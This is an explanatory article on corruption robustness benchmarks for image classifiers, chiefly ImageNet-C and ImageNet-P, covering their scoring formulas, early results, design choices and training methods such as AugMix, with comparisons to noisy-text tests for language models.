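# Corruption robustness benchmarks for image classifiers and their use as a model for testing language systems on noisy text

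## What a corruption benchmark measures

A corruption benchmark measures how much worse a machine-learning model performs on damaged inputs than on clean ones. Its builder takes an existing test with known answers, damages every item in predefined ways, such as blurring photographs or adding spelling mistakes to questions, and runs the same model on both versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the best-known example, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It is a damaged copy of a standard photograph collection. Researchers have since built similar tests for systems that process text.

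A person would name the same breed in a sharp photograph of a beagle and in a badly out-of-focus copy, and would give the same answer to "How much does a goat weigh?" and "How mcuh does a gaot wiegh?" Suppose that a program names the breed correctly in 80 of 100 sharp photographs but in only 50 of the out-of-focus copies, and that another program loses as many points when questions are misspelled. Since nothing else differed between the first program's two runs, we can at least conclude that blur of this strength caused a net loss of 30 correct answers. We can't yet conclude how the program would do in fog, against someone trying to fool it, or on photographs blurred by a shaky hand.

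An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers fit it to a large collection of labelled examples, called the training set, and evaluate it on a test set that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test items it labels correctly, and the error rate is the share it labels incorrectly. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces benchmarking to splitting the data this way and then ranking models on the test set.

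Training and test sets usually come from one source, so they contain much the same mix of subjects, cameras and lighting. That mix is the training distribution, and a distribution shift is a difference between it and the mix in data the model is later given. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of research on language systems, defines robustness in general as a model's accuracy on examples from a different distribution than the one it was trained on. Someone can create the new distribution by editing test items, as a corruption benchmark does, or collect examples that already differ, such as writing by people who speak another dialect.

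A language model answers the typed question. It is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and it continues the text it is given, which is called the prompt. The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typing error can change how a word is split into tokens.

### Three definitions of robustness

"Robustness" covers several properties, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give formulas for three of them. They write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label, and 𝒟 for the distribution from which input-label pairs are drawn. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*.

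Corruption robustness is average accuracy over a set *C* of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

A corruption benchmark applies each corruption to every input, records the accuracy, and averages over the corruptions. In principle, each corruption is weighted by how often it occurs in the world. Those frequencies are hard to obtain, and ImageNet-C gives its 15 corruption types equal weight, so in practice the score is an average over a chosen list of corruptions.

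Perturbation robustness is the average rate at which the model keeps its own answer under small changes ε from a set ℰ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\right]$$

The comparison does not use the correct label *y*, so the test images do not need labels. However, a classifier that outputs "beagle" for every image also gets a perfect score.

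Accuracy can also hide instability. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example using ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. ResNet50 correctly labelled one of three original photographs and two of six copies with altered brightness, so its accuracy was one third on both sets. But one of the six copies received a different label from its original.

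Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst change that fits within a small budget *b*:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here δ is a pattern of numbers added to the pixels, and ‖δ‖ₚ is its size. Strictly, the formula uses one δ for all images, because the minimum is outside the probability. Researchers usually run attacks that choose a new δ for each image, which can only lower the score. In one common attack, the attacker computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction increases the error. Any one attack gives only an upper estimate of adversarial robustness, since a stronger one may find more failures.

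### Ten images and two models

An invented example shows how much the three measures can differ. Two classifiers, A and B, label ten images, first clean and then under blur, noise and fog. For simplicity, the example uses the same three kinds of damage to measure both corruption and perturbation robustness, although a real perturbation test uses milder changes. An attacker then gets one attempt at each image against each model, using an attack built for that model.

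| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean images | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct under blur | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct under noise | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct under fog | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Corruption robustness | 21 of 30 (70%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Perturbation robustness | 24 of 30 (80%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Correct under attack | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

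Model B never changes its label for an image, even for the four it gets wrong, so its agreement with itself is perfect. Model A also repeats its one clean mistake under each corruption, which raises its agreement from 21 to 24. Model A scores higher on corruption robustness, but Model B scores higher on the other two measures. The attack row can't be worked out from the rows above it, because blur and fog can change an image far more than the attacker's budget allows. The number of images still classified correctly under attack could be anything from zero up to the clean score.

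The size of the drop in accuracy is also misleading here. Model A's accuracy falls from 90% to an average of 70%, while Model B's does not fall at all, but A labels at least as many images correctly as B under every corruption. Someone choosing a classifier for foggy roads would want to know both the drop in accuracy and the accuracy in fog.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that VGG networks, an older family of classifiers, were less accurate on corrupted images than the newer ResNets but could be at least as stable under small perturbations.

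The clearest evidence on attacks comes from Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They scored each model by dividing its accuracy on damaged or attacked images by its accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss. Training a ResNet-18 on ten common kinds of damage raised its average score on them from 0.85 to 0.97, but its score under a simple attack with full access to the model stayed at 0.02. Training on attacked images instead raised the attack score to 0.62 and left the average for common damage at 0.85.

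Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two properties are independent. The average scores fit that conclusion, but the scores for individual corruptions changed. Training on attacked images raised the score for Gaussian noise (random speckle) from 0.81 to 0.91 and for blur from 0.78 to 0.91, but lowered the score for contrast from 0.87 to 0.78 and for brightness from 0.94 to 0.87. These gains and losses happened to cancel in the average, so a benchmark with more noise and blur would have shown a benefit from attack training.

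Rankings can also depend on a detail of the definition. When Hu and colleagues compared six classifiers under Gaussian noise, a ResNeXt-101 ranked first on accuracy but fifth on consistency, even though it kept its answer on 99.7% of the images, more than any of the other five. It ranked fifth because the method uses each model's own consistency on barely altered images as its target, which was 99.8% for this model.

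### What the builder freezes

Corruption benchmarks use a design that may be called fixed-environment evaluation. Before any model runs, the builder fixes the task, the items, the correct answers, the scoring rule and the corruptions, including their severity (how strong the damage is, usually in five steps), so that only the model varies.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) uses FineWeb10B-C, a set of web text with added typing errors, to compare language models trained with Muon and Adam, two algorithms for training neural networks. There are four kinds of error, all within words: two adjacent letters swapped, a letter dropped, a letter added, or a neighbouring key struck by mistake. Each comes at five severities. The researchers apply the errors to the raw text before tokenization and save the resulting files, so that every model is tested on the same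 text. They score the models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, instead of counting correct answers.

Saving the corrupted images matters because most corruptions are partly random. In ImageNet-C, every image has its own fog pattern. If each laboratory generated new fog, part of the difference between two published scores would come from differences in the fog. With saved files, two models are tested on identical images, and anyone who doubts a result can rerun the same test.

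Repeating a result takes more care with language models because they often choose the next token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Brittlebench*, a 2026 study of how altered prompts affect test scores, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues ran each condition once. They treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound because some of the variation may be chance. A frozen test of a language model therefore has to fix the sampling settings and the instruction wording as well as the questions. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

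The comparison between models also holds only for the corruptions included in the benchmark. Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change to the prompts altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, which is a good reason to publish the score for each corruption alongside the average.

Developers may tune their models to a test that never changes. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports little sign of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions with ordinary test sets, where entrants repeatedly checked their progress against one set of held-out data before a final ranking on another. The risk is greater for corruption benchmarks, because the method for corrupting the images is often public and developers can train on images corrupted the same way. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask researchers to state whether they have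 done it.

A fixed test cannot capture some of what happens in use. An attacker studies the model and adapts, so a score on fixed corruptions can make a system look safer than it is. A user who gets a useless reply may retype the question, in which case the score makes the system look worse than it is by counting as a failure something the user fixed in ten seconds. A task can also change while the work is under way, as when new instructions arrive halfway through a long job. Researchers have tried benchmarks that keep collecting new, harder items as models improve, but *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of research there, reports a proof that progress on them can stall after a few rounds.

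### The assumption that the answer stays the same

Builders of corruption benchmarks reuse the original labels because they assume that damaging an input doesn't change the correct answer. But if a typo turns "goat" into "boat", the prompt becomes a valid question about boats, and a model that answers it sensibly is marked wrong. If fog completely hides a beagle, the label is still "beagle", although no viewer could find one in the image.

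Hu and colleagues tested how much corruption people tolerate in photographs. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one contained a car. The researchers scored the visible change in each image from 0 to 1 and looked for the point at which people's accuracy dropped. For frost, accuracy held up to a change of about 0.84. ImageNet-C matches these limits poorly. Its brightness changes go beyond what people tolerated, while its Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stop short of it. The limits also depend on the task. People given more time would tolerate more damage, and people asked to name a dog's breed would probably tolerate less.

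Text needs its own check, because how visible a changed letter is doesn't show whether it alters the meaning. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a significant share of texts altered by existing methods had lost their original label or left human raters disagreeing about it. Raters may also call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, so *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes asking them directly whether the meaning has survived, and accepting a change only if the average rating reaches 4 out of 5.

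Romanou and colleagues use a narrower criterion that suits a benchmark better. The expected answer must stay the same, and the prompt must keep the information needed to reach it. They had a language model judge 100 samples for each combination of test and type of change. For the riskiest types, such as typing errors and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 samples per combination. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the prompt kept all crucial information. That figure combines harmless changes, such as stray spaces around a prompt, with changes that can make a question unanswerable, so the share of spoiled questions could be higher for typing errors alone.

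## ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, 2018 to 2019

Speech researchers shared noisy test recordings long before image researchers shared damaged test photographs. Hirsch and Pearce published Aurora, a framework for testing speech recognisers under noise, in 2000. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite it in the background to ImageNet-C. They note that speech research has concentrated more on street noise, background chatter and wind than on recordings altered by an attacker, because ordinary noise is always present and recognisers still fail on it. Image researchers had put more effort into attacks, and the groups that did study blur and noise each made their own test.

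### Earlier tests on damaged photographs

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four leading classifiers on photographs with blur, noise, altered contrast or one of two kinds of compression. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. Developers usually trained such networks on high-quality photographs, so an obvious remedy was to add low-quality ones to the training data.

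Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, tried this with VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet's photographs of 1,000 object categories. They fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training briefly on new examples. They trained one version on photographs with defocus blur and another on photographs with simulated camera shake, each mixed with sharp ones. The table gives the share of test photographs for which the correct label was among the network's five best guesses.

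| Test photographs | Original network | Fine-tuned with defocus blur | Fine-tuned with camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Strong defocus blur | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Straight-line motion blur | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% |

Training on camera shake improved accuracy on every type of blur. Training on defocus blur improved accuracy on camera shake but slightly lowered it on straight-line motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest the drop occurred because defocus removes fine detail equally in all directions, while straight-line motion removes it in only one. Hendrycks and Dietterich later summarised the study as finding that training on one type of blur does not carry over to others, which is more negative than these results.

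Networks trained on one kind of noise can fail on another that looks similar. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several kinds of image damage and had it sort images into 16 categories, so that guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. Each network beat people on the damage it had trained on. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa. The researchers then trained networks on every kind of damage except one of these two noises. Accuracy on the missing noise was 11 to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

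Training on one corruption sometimes helped with another, but how similar the two looked to a person was a poor predictor of when it would.

People coped much better than networks with image damage they had not practised on. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) asked people to classify images shown for a fifth of a second each, and gave the same task to three networks trained on ordinary photographs. Moderate noise lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 89.9% to 44.0% and people's from 80.5% to 75.1%. Under heavy noise, two of the networks labelled almost everything a bottle.

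Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to tell ten breeds of dog apart in blurred and noisy photographs. People were much more accurate than the networks, even networks fine-tuned on the same type of damage. The 2018 study found that specialised networks beat people, but it tested them under very different conditions. Dodge and Karam had only 250 training photographs, and their human subjects could look at sample pictures of each breed while deciding. In the 2018 study, people saw each image for a fifth of a second, and the networks learned from about a fifth of ImageNet's training set.

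Commercial systems also failed on noise. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) added impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, to photographs in steps of 5% until Google's image-labelling service returned completely different labels. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, this took 14.25% noise on average and never more than 35%. With 10% noise, the service's top label for a teapot was "Biology". Because the noise level varied by photograph, the 14.25% average can't be compared with an accuracy measured at one fixed noise level.

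The other results were hard to compare too. One group counted an answer as correct if any of five guesses from 1,000 labels was right, another used 16 categories and a third used ten breeds of dog. "Noise" could mean Gaussian, uniform or impulse noise, each with its strength measured on a different scale. A researcher with a new method could also choose the corruptions on which it did best. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a common dataset partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

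### How ImageNet-C is built

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), the first version of this work, appeared in July 2018. It paired ImageNet-C with Icons-50, a dataset of 10,000 computer icons for testing whether a classifier can handle an unfamiliar drawing style. The 2019 paper kept ImageNet-C and replaced Icons-50 with ImageNet-P, which tests perturbation robustness.

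ImageNet-C uses only ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, 50 from each category, which are separate from the training photographs. A program applies 15 types of corruption to every photograph at five severities. That makes 75 corrupted copies of each photograph, for a total of 3.75 million test images.

| Family | Corruption types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the uneven arrival of light itself, bit errors |
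| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing towards its subject |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice crystals on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | Poor lighting, small regions stretched or squeezed, an enlarged low-resolution image, file compression |

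The damage can be barely noticeable at severity 1 and ruin the picture at severity 5. The program also varies the damage within each severity where possible, as it does with fog.

Adjusting a method on the test corruptions would invalidate the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore provide four other corruptions for development, one for each family, which don't count towards the score. They are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (drops of rain or mud on the lens) and saturation (colours made stronger or weaker).

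In the 2018 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that networks should not be trained on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discouraged such training. They allow other distortions, including uniform noise, and the usual cropping and mirroring of training photographs.

The rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions exists because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people have no trouble with a new Instagram filter. The rule relies on researchers' honesty, and it matters because, as the noise experiments above show, a network can score over 70% on a noise it was trained on and close to guessing on one that looks similar.

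Laboratories with less computing power can use editions with smaller images, such as CIFAR-10-C, which is based on a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. Its scores are best treated separately, because Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in 2018 that results on images of that size did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

### From error rates to mCE

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain error rate under fog means little next to one under brighter light. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The result for one type of corruption is the Corruption Error:

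$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{E_{1,c}^f+E_{2,c}^f+\dots+E_{5,c}^f}{E_{1,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}+E_{2,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}+\dots+E_{5,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Here *E* is the share of images for which classifier *f*'s top prediction is wrong under corruption *c*, and its first subscript gives the severity, *s*, from 1 to 5. Researchers multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption. A lower score is better. The mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 Corruption Errors.

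A second score uses only the rise in error above the network's error on clean photographs:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The average over the 15 types is the relative mCE. The 2019 paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so someone following it literally might subtract the clean error only once. The published scores fit only if the clean error is subtracted at every severity.

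The next table shows how to calculate both scores for ResNet-50, which has a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. The paper gives all the figures except ResNet-50's error rates, which are approximate because they are calculated from the other figures.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
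| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 73% | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 76% | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 61% | 75 | 97 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6% | 73% | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 61% | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 64% | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7% | 68% | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7% | 62% | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54% | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57 | 62 |
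| Contrast | 85.3% | 61% | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6% | 55% | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelate | 71.8% | 55% | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7% | 47% | 77 | 132 |
| Average | 78.9% | 61% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

On Gaussian noise, AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of the images and ResNet-50 about 70.9%, so ResNet-50's Corruption Error is 70.9 ÷ 88.6 = 0.80, or 80. For the relative score, ResNet-50's error rises from its level on clean images by 70.9 − 23.9 = 47.0 points and AlexNet's by 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1 points, a ratio of 1.04, or 104. ResNet-50's 15 rounded Corruption Errors add up to 1,153 and average 76.9, which differs from the published mCE of 76.7 only because of rounding.

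An mCE of 76.7 is easy to misread as an error rate. ResNet-50's actual error rate over the 75 corruptions is about 61%.

A network's mCE can improve while its relative mCE gets worse. On corrupted images, ResNet-50's error rate is on average about 18 percentage points lower than AlexNet's, so its mCE is well below 100. On clean images, its error rate is 19.6 points lower. Corruption therefore raises ResNet-50's error slightly more than AlexNet's, by about 37 points compared with 35, which puts its relative mCE above 100. ResNet-50 also has a better mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (76.7 against 84.7) but a slightly worse relative mCE (105.0 against 103.9).

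Relative mCE is not useful by itself. A classifier that labelled every image "beagle" would be wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images. Because its error would not rise, its relative mCE would be a perfect 0, even though its mCE would be about 129.

### Image sequences and flip probability

Each test item in ImageNet-P is a sequence of more than 30 frames that begins with a clean validation photograph and changes it very slightly. The ten types of change are Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, rotation, tilt, change of scale and a sideways slide of one pixel per frame.

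The score is the flip probability, the share of comparisons in which the label changes. For *m* sequences of *n* frames made with perturbation *p*, it is:

$$\mathrm{FP}_p=\frac{N_1+N_2+\dots+N_m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

Here *N*₁ is the number of times the label changes from one frame to the next in the first sequence, *N*₂ is the number in the second, and so on. For the noise sequences, each frame's label is compared with that of the clean first frame instead, because each noisy frame is made from the original image, not from the frame before it.

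Suppose a network labels five frames beagle, beagle, basset, beagle, beagle. If the frames form a sliding sequence, ImageNet-P compares each one with the frame before it, so the label flips in two of four comparisons, or 50%. If they form a noise sequence, it compares each later frame with the first, so the label flips in one of four, or 25%.

ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on scale changes, or nearly five label changes per 30-step sequence, although neighbouring frames look almost the same. As with Corruption Error, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's result, here 23.5%, which gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66. The mean flip rate, or mFR, averages these rates over the ten perturbation types.

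A flip can even correct a wrong label. Hendrycks and Dietterich found no natural way to define a relative version of the score, so it is hard to say how much of a lower flip rate comes from greater accuracy on the original photographs.

They also compare each network's five best guesses from frame to frame, and the two stability measures sometimes give conflicting results. They write that batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, made VGG-19 less stable. The five-guess measure did get worse, from 78.6 to 80.5, but the mean flip rate improved slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1.

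### What the first results showed

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks from AlexNet (2012) onwards. Lower is better in every column.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 |
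| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE by nearly a quarter, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate in general, and that corruption robustness itself had barely changed.

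How far to accept this depends on what "in itself" means, because relative mCE compares rises in error, and a less accurate network has less room to get worse. If a corruption made every photograph unrecognisable, AlexNet's error would rise by about 56 points and ResNet-50's by about 76. ResNet-50 would get a relative score of about 135, even though both networks would be guessing.

Robustness appears to have improved when measured by a ratio like the one Laugros and colleagues used. On the published ImageNet-C averages, AlexNet keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 about 51%. This calculation and the percentage-point comparison are both correct, but the safest statement is that the gap in percentage points between clean and corrupted accuracy stayed about the same. Later researchers measured how much accuracy a network has beyond what its clean accuracy predicts, which they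 call effective robustness.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also write that "superhuman" classifiers are "decidedly subhuman". They did not test people on ImageNet-C, so that comparison relies on the earlier studies, which tested people on noisy and blurred images but not, for example, on images with frost or JPEG compression.

The lower rows of the table are more encouraging, because the DenseNets and ResNeXts there are more robust than their clean accuracy can explain. Both do more of what Hendrycks and Dietterich call feature aggregation. Each DenseNet layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, and each ResNeXt block adds together the results of many parallel branches. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but has a lower mCE. ResNeXt-50's clean error is only one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower.

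Larger networks also did better. ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1, compared with 68.2 and 88.6 for the smaller ResNeXt-50. A CondenseNet, a network slimmed down for small devices, had an mCE of 80.8, and an even slimmer one had 84.6. These results go against the idea that simpler models should be more robust. However, the networks were already trained, possibly in different ways, so the table can't show exactly how much of each gain came from the design.

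Networks that process an image at several levels of detail at once also did somewhat better than ResNet-50, although their clean errors were slightly higher. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested two, a Multigrid network with an mCE of 73.3 and an MSDNet with an mCE of 73.6.

Repairing the image before classification gave mixed results. Contrast equalisation, which evens out light and dark within small regions, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. Speech researchers had used a related technique to standardise recordings. Some of this small gain may come from extra training, because Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned the network for five more passes through the processed photographs and compared it with the original network.

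Hosseini and colleagues had found that a noise filter restored most of the labels from Google's service, and had recommended filtering as an easy fix. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that applying a different noise-removal method before classification made ResNet-50 less robust, raising its mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. They attributed this to the method also smoothing away fine detail in images without noise, where the losses outweighed the gains on noisy images. Hosseini and colleagues had tested their filters only on noisy images, so they could not have detected such losses.

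Adversarial logit pairing is a defence that trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and an attacked copy of it. Other researchers soon found attacks that got past it, but fine-tuning a network this way still lowered its flip probability on a small-image edition of ImageNet-P by 41% in relative terms. A method can therefore fail against determined attackers and still make a network's predictions more stable under ordinary image changes.

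### The choices behind the score

Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts the corruptions on a comparable scale, but it also gives more weight to the corruptions that AlexNet handled well. Lowering a network's error by ten percentage points on brightness reduces its mCE by about 1.2. The same improvement on impulse noise reduces it by only about 0.7, because AlexNet did much worse on that corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline network would do in place of AlexNet. That is true for the scaling, but another baseline would change the weights and could reverse the order of two networks with similar scores.

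The effect is much stronger for relative mCE. Brightness raised AlexNet's error by only 13 points and JPEG compression by only 17, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies every difference. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has a relative score of 229 on JPEG compression. Without it, SqueezeNet's relative mCE would be about 110 instead of 117.9. ResNet-50's relative mCE would be just under 100 without the elastic and JPEG corruptions, which is another reason to read its score of 105.0 as about the same as AlexNet's rather than worse.

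One advantage of using AlexNet as the baseline is that its errors are published constants, so scores from 2019 and several years later use the same scale.

mCE weights all corruptions equally, regardless of how often they occur in the real world, so frosted glass counts as much as a change in brightness, which is an everyday occurrence in photography. The three types of noise look alike, and ResNet-50 scores nearly the same on each, so a network that handles one well may get credit three times for the same ability.

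An average can also hide differences that matter to a particular user. The Multigrid network and the MSDNet are only 0.3 apart on mCE, but the Multigrid network is noticeably better on noise. ResNet-50's error is about 73% over the noise corruptions and 54% over the weather ones. Someone choosing a classifier for a snowplough's camera would need the scores for snow, frost and fog rather than those for noise.

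Hendrycks and Dietterich also chose the five severity levels themselves, and the same level can reduce accuracy more for one corruption than for another. Averaged over all five levels, brightness raised AlexNet's error to 56.5%, while impulse noise raised it to 92.3%, which leaves little room to distinguish between poor networks. SqueezeNet misclassified about 97% of the impulse-noise images. Hu and colleagues found that the severity levels don't match the limits of human perception either. The five levels of each corruption are weighted equally, although slight blur is presumably much more common in real photographs than extreme blur.

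ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage. Compression discards fine detail, which is what noise adds, so it may alter some corruptions more than others. Geirhos and colleagues noticed in 2017 that saving low-contrast images as JPEGs lowered networks' scores on them. Researchers who re-create the corruptions from the public code and feed the results straight to a network skip the compression, so their scores are not strictly comparable with scores on the downloaded files.

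## Training methods that raised the scores, and tests on unfamiliar corruptions

In Hendrycks and Dietterich's first tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. By the end of 2019, researchers had brought the same network below 70 without changing its design, mostly through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training photographs. The benchmark's rules discourage training on its own corruptions, so researchers altered the photographs in other ways and checked whether this also lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C.

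### AugMix

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) blends several randomly edited copies of a photograph into one training image. The edits are simple, such as rotating the photograph, shifting it sideways or posterising it (reducing the number of distinct colour levels). They come from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the edits that most improve accuracy on clean images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness edits because those edits overlap with ImageNet-C, and they used no noise or blur.

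For each photograph, the program does the following:

1. It picks one, two or three edits at random and applies them one after another, choosing the strength at random where an edit has one.
2. It repeats this from the original photograph until it has three edited copies.
3. It draws three random weights that add up to 1 and averages the copies pixel by pixel using those weights.
4. It draws one more random weight, *m*, and blends the average with the original.

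As a formula, with *w* for the weights of the three copies:

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x_{\text{orig}}+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

If *m* is 0.4 and the copies' weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original supplies 40% of each pixel's value and the copies supply 30%, 18% and 12%. Blending short chains of edits adds variety while usually leaving the object visible, whereas a single long chain soon makes a photograph unrecognisable.

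The method also changes what the network learns from each image. A classifier gives every label a probability, and training reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability. AugMix makes two blended versions of each photograph and adds a penalty if the network's probabilities for the original and the two versions disagree:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_{1}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_{2}\|M]\Big)$$

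*M* is the average of the three sets of probabilities, KL measures how far each set is from that average, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The part multiplied by λ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose a network with only two labels gives "beagle" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.8 and 0.4 on the blended versions. The average is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.11, whereas it would be zero if all three agreed.

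On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. Its error on clean photographs also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. On ImageNet-P, the mean flip rate fell from 57.2 to 37.4, as one would expect from a method that directly penalises disagreement between predictions.

AugMix's baseline had an mCE of 80.6, but Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported 76.7 for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error. AugMix's improvement is therefore 12.2 points over its own baseline but only 8.3 over the earlier one. Differences in training can evidently change mCE by several points without changing clean accuracy, so a method's gain is best measured against a baseline from the same laboratory.

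Hendrycks and colleagues also added the parts of AugMix separately to a network for CIFAR-10-C, the edition with small images.

| Training method | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random chain of edits | 17.0% |
| One chain, with the consistency penalty | 14.7% |
| Blended chains, without the penalty | 13.1% |
| Blended chains, with the penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% |

A single random chain accounts for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained. The blending and the penalty also help, but most of the improvement comes from training the network on more varied images.

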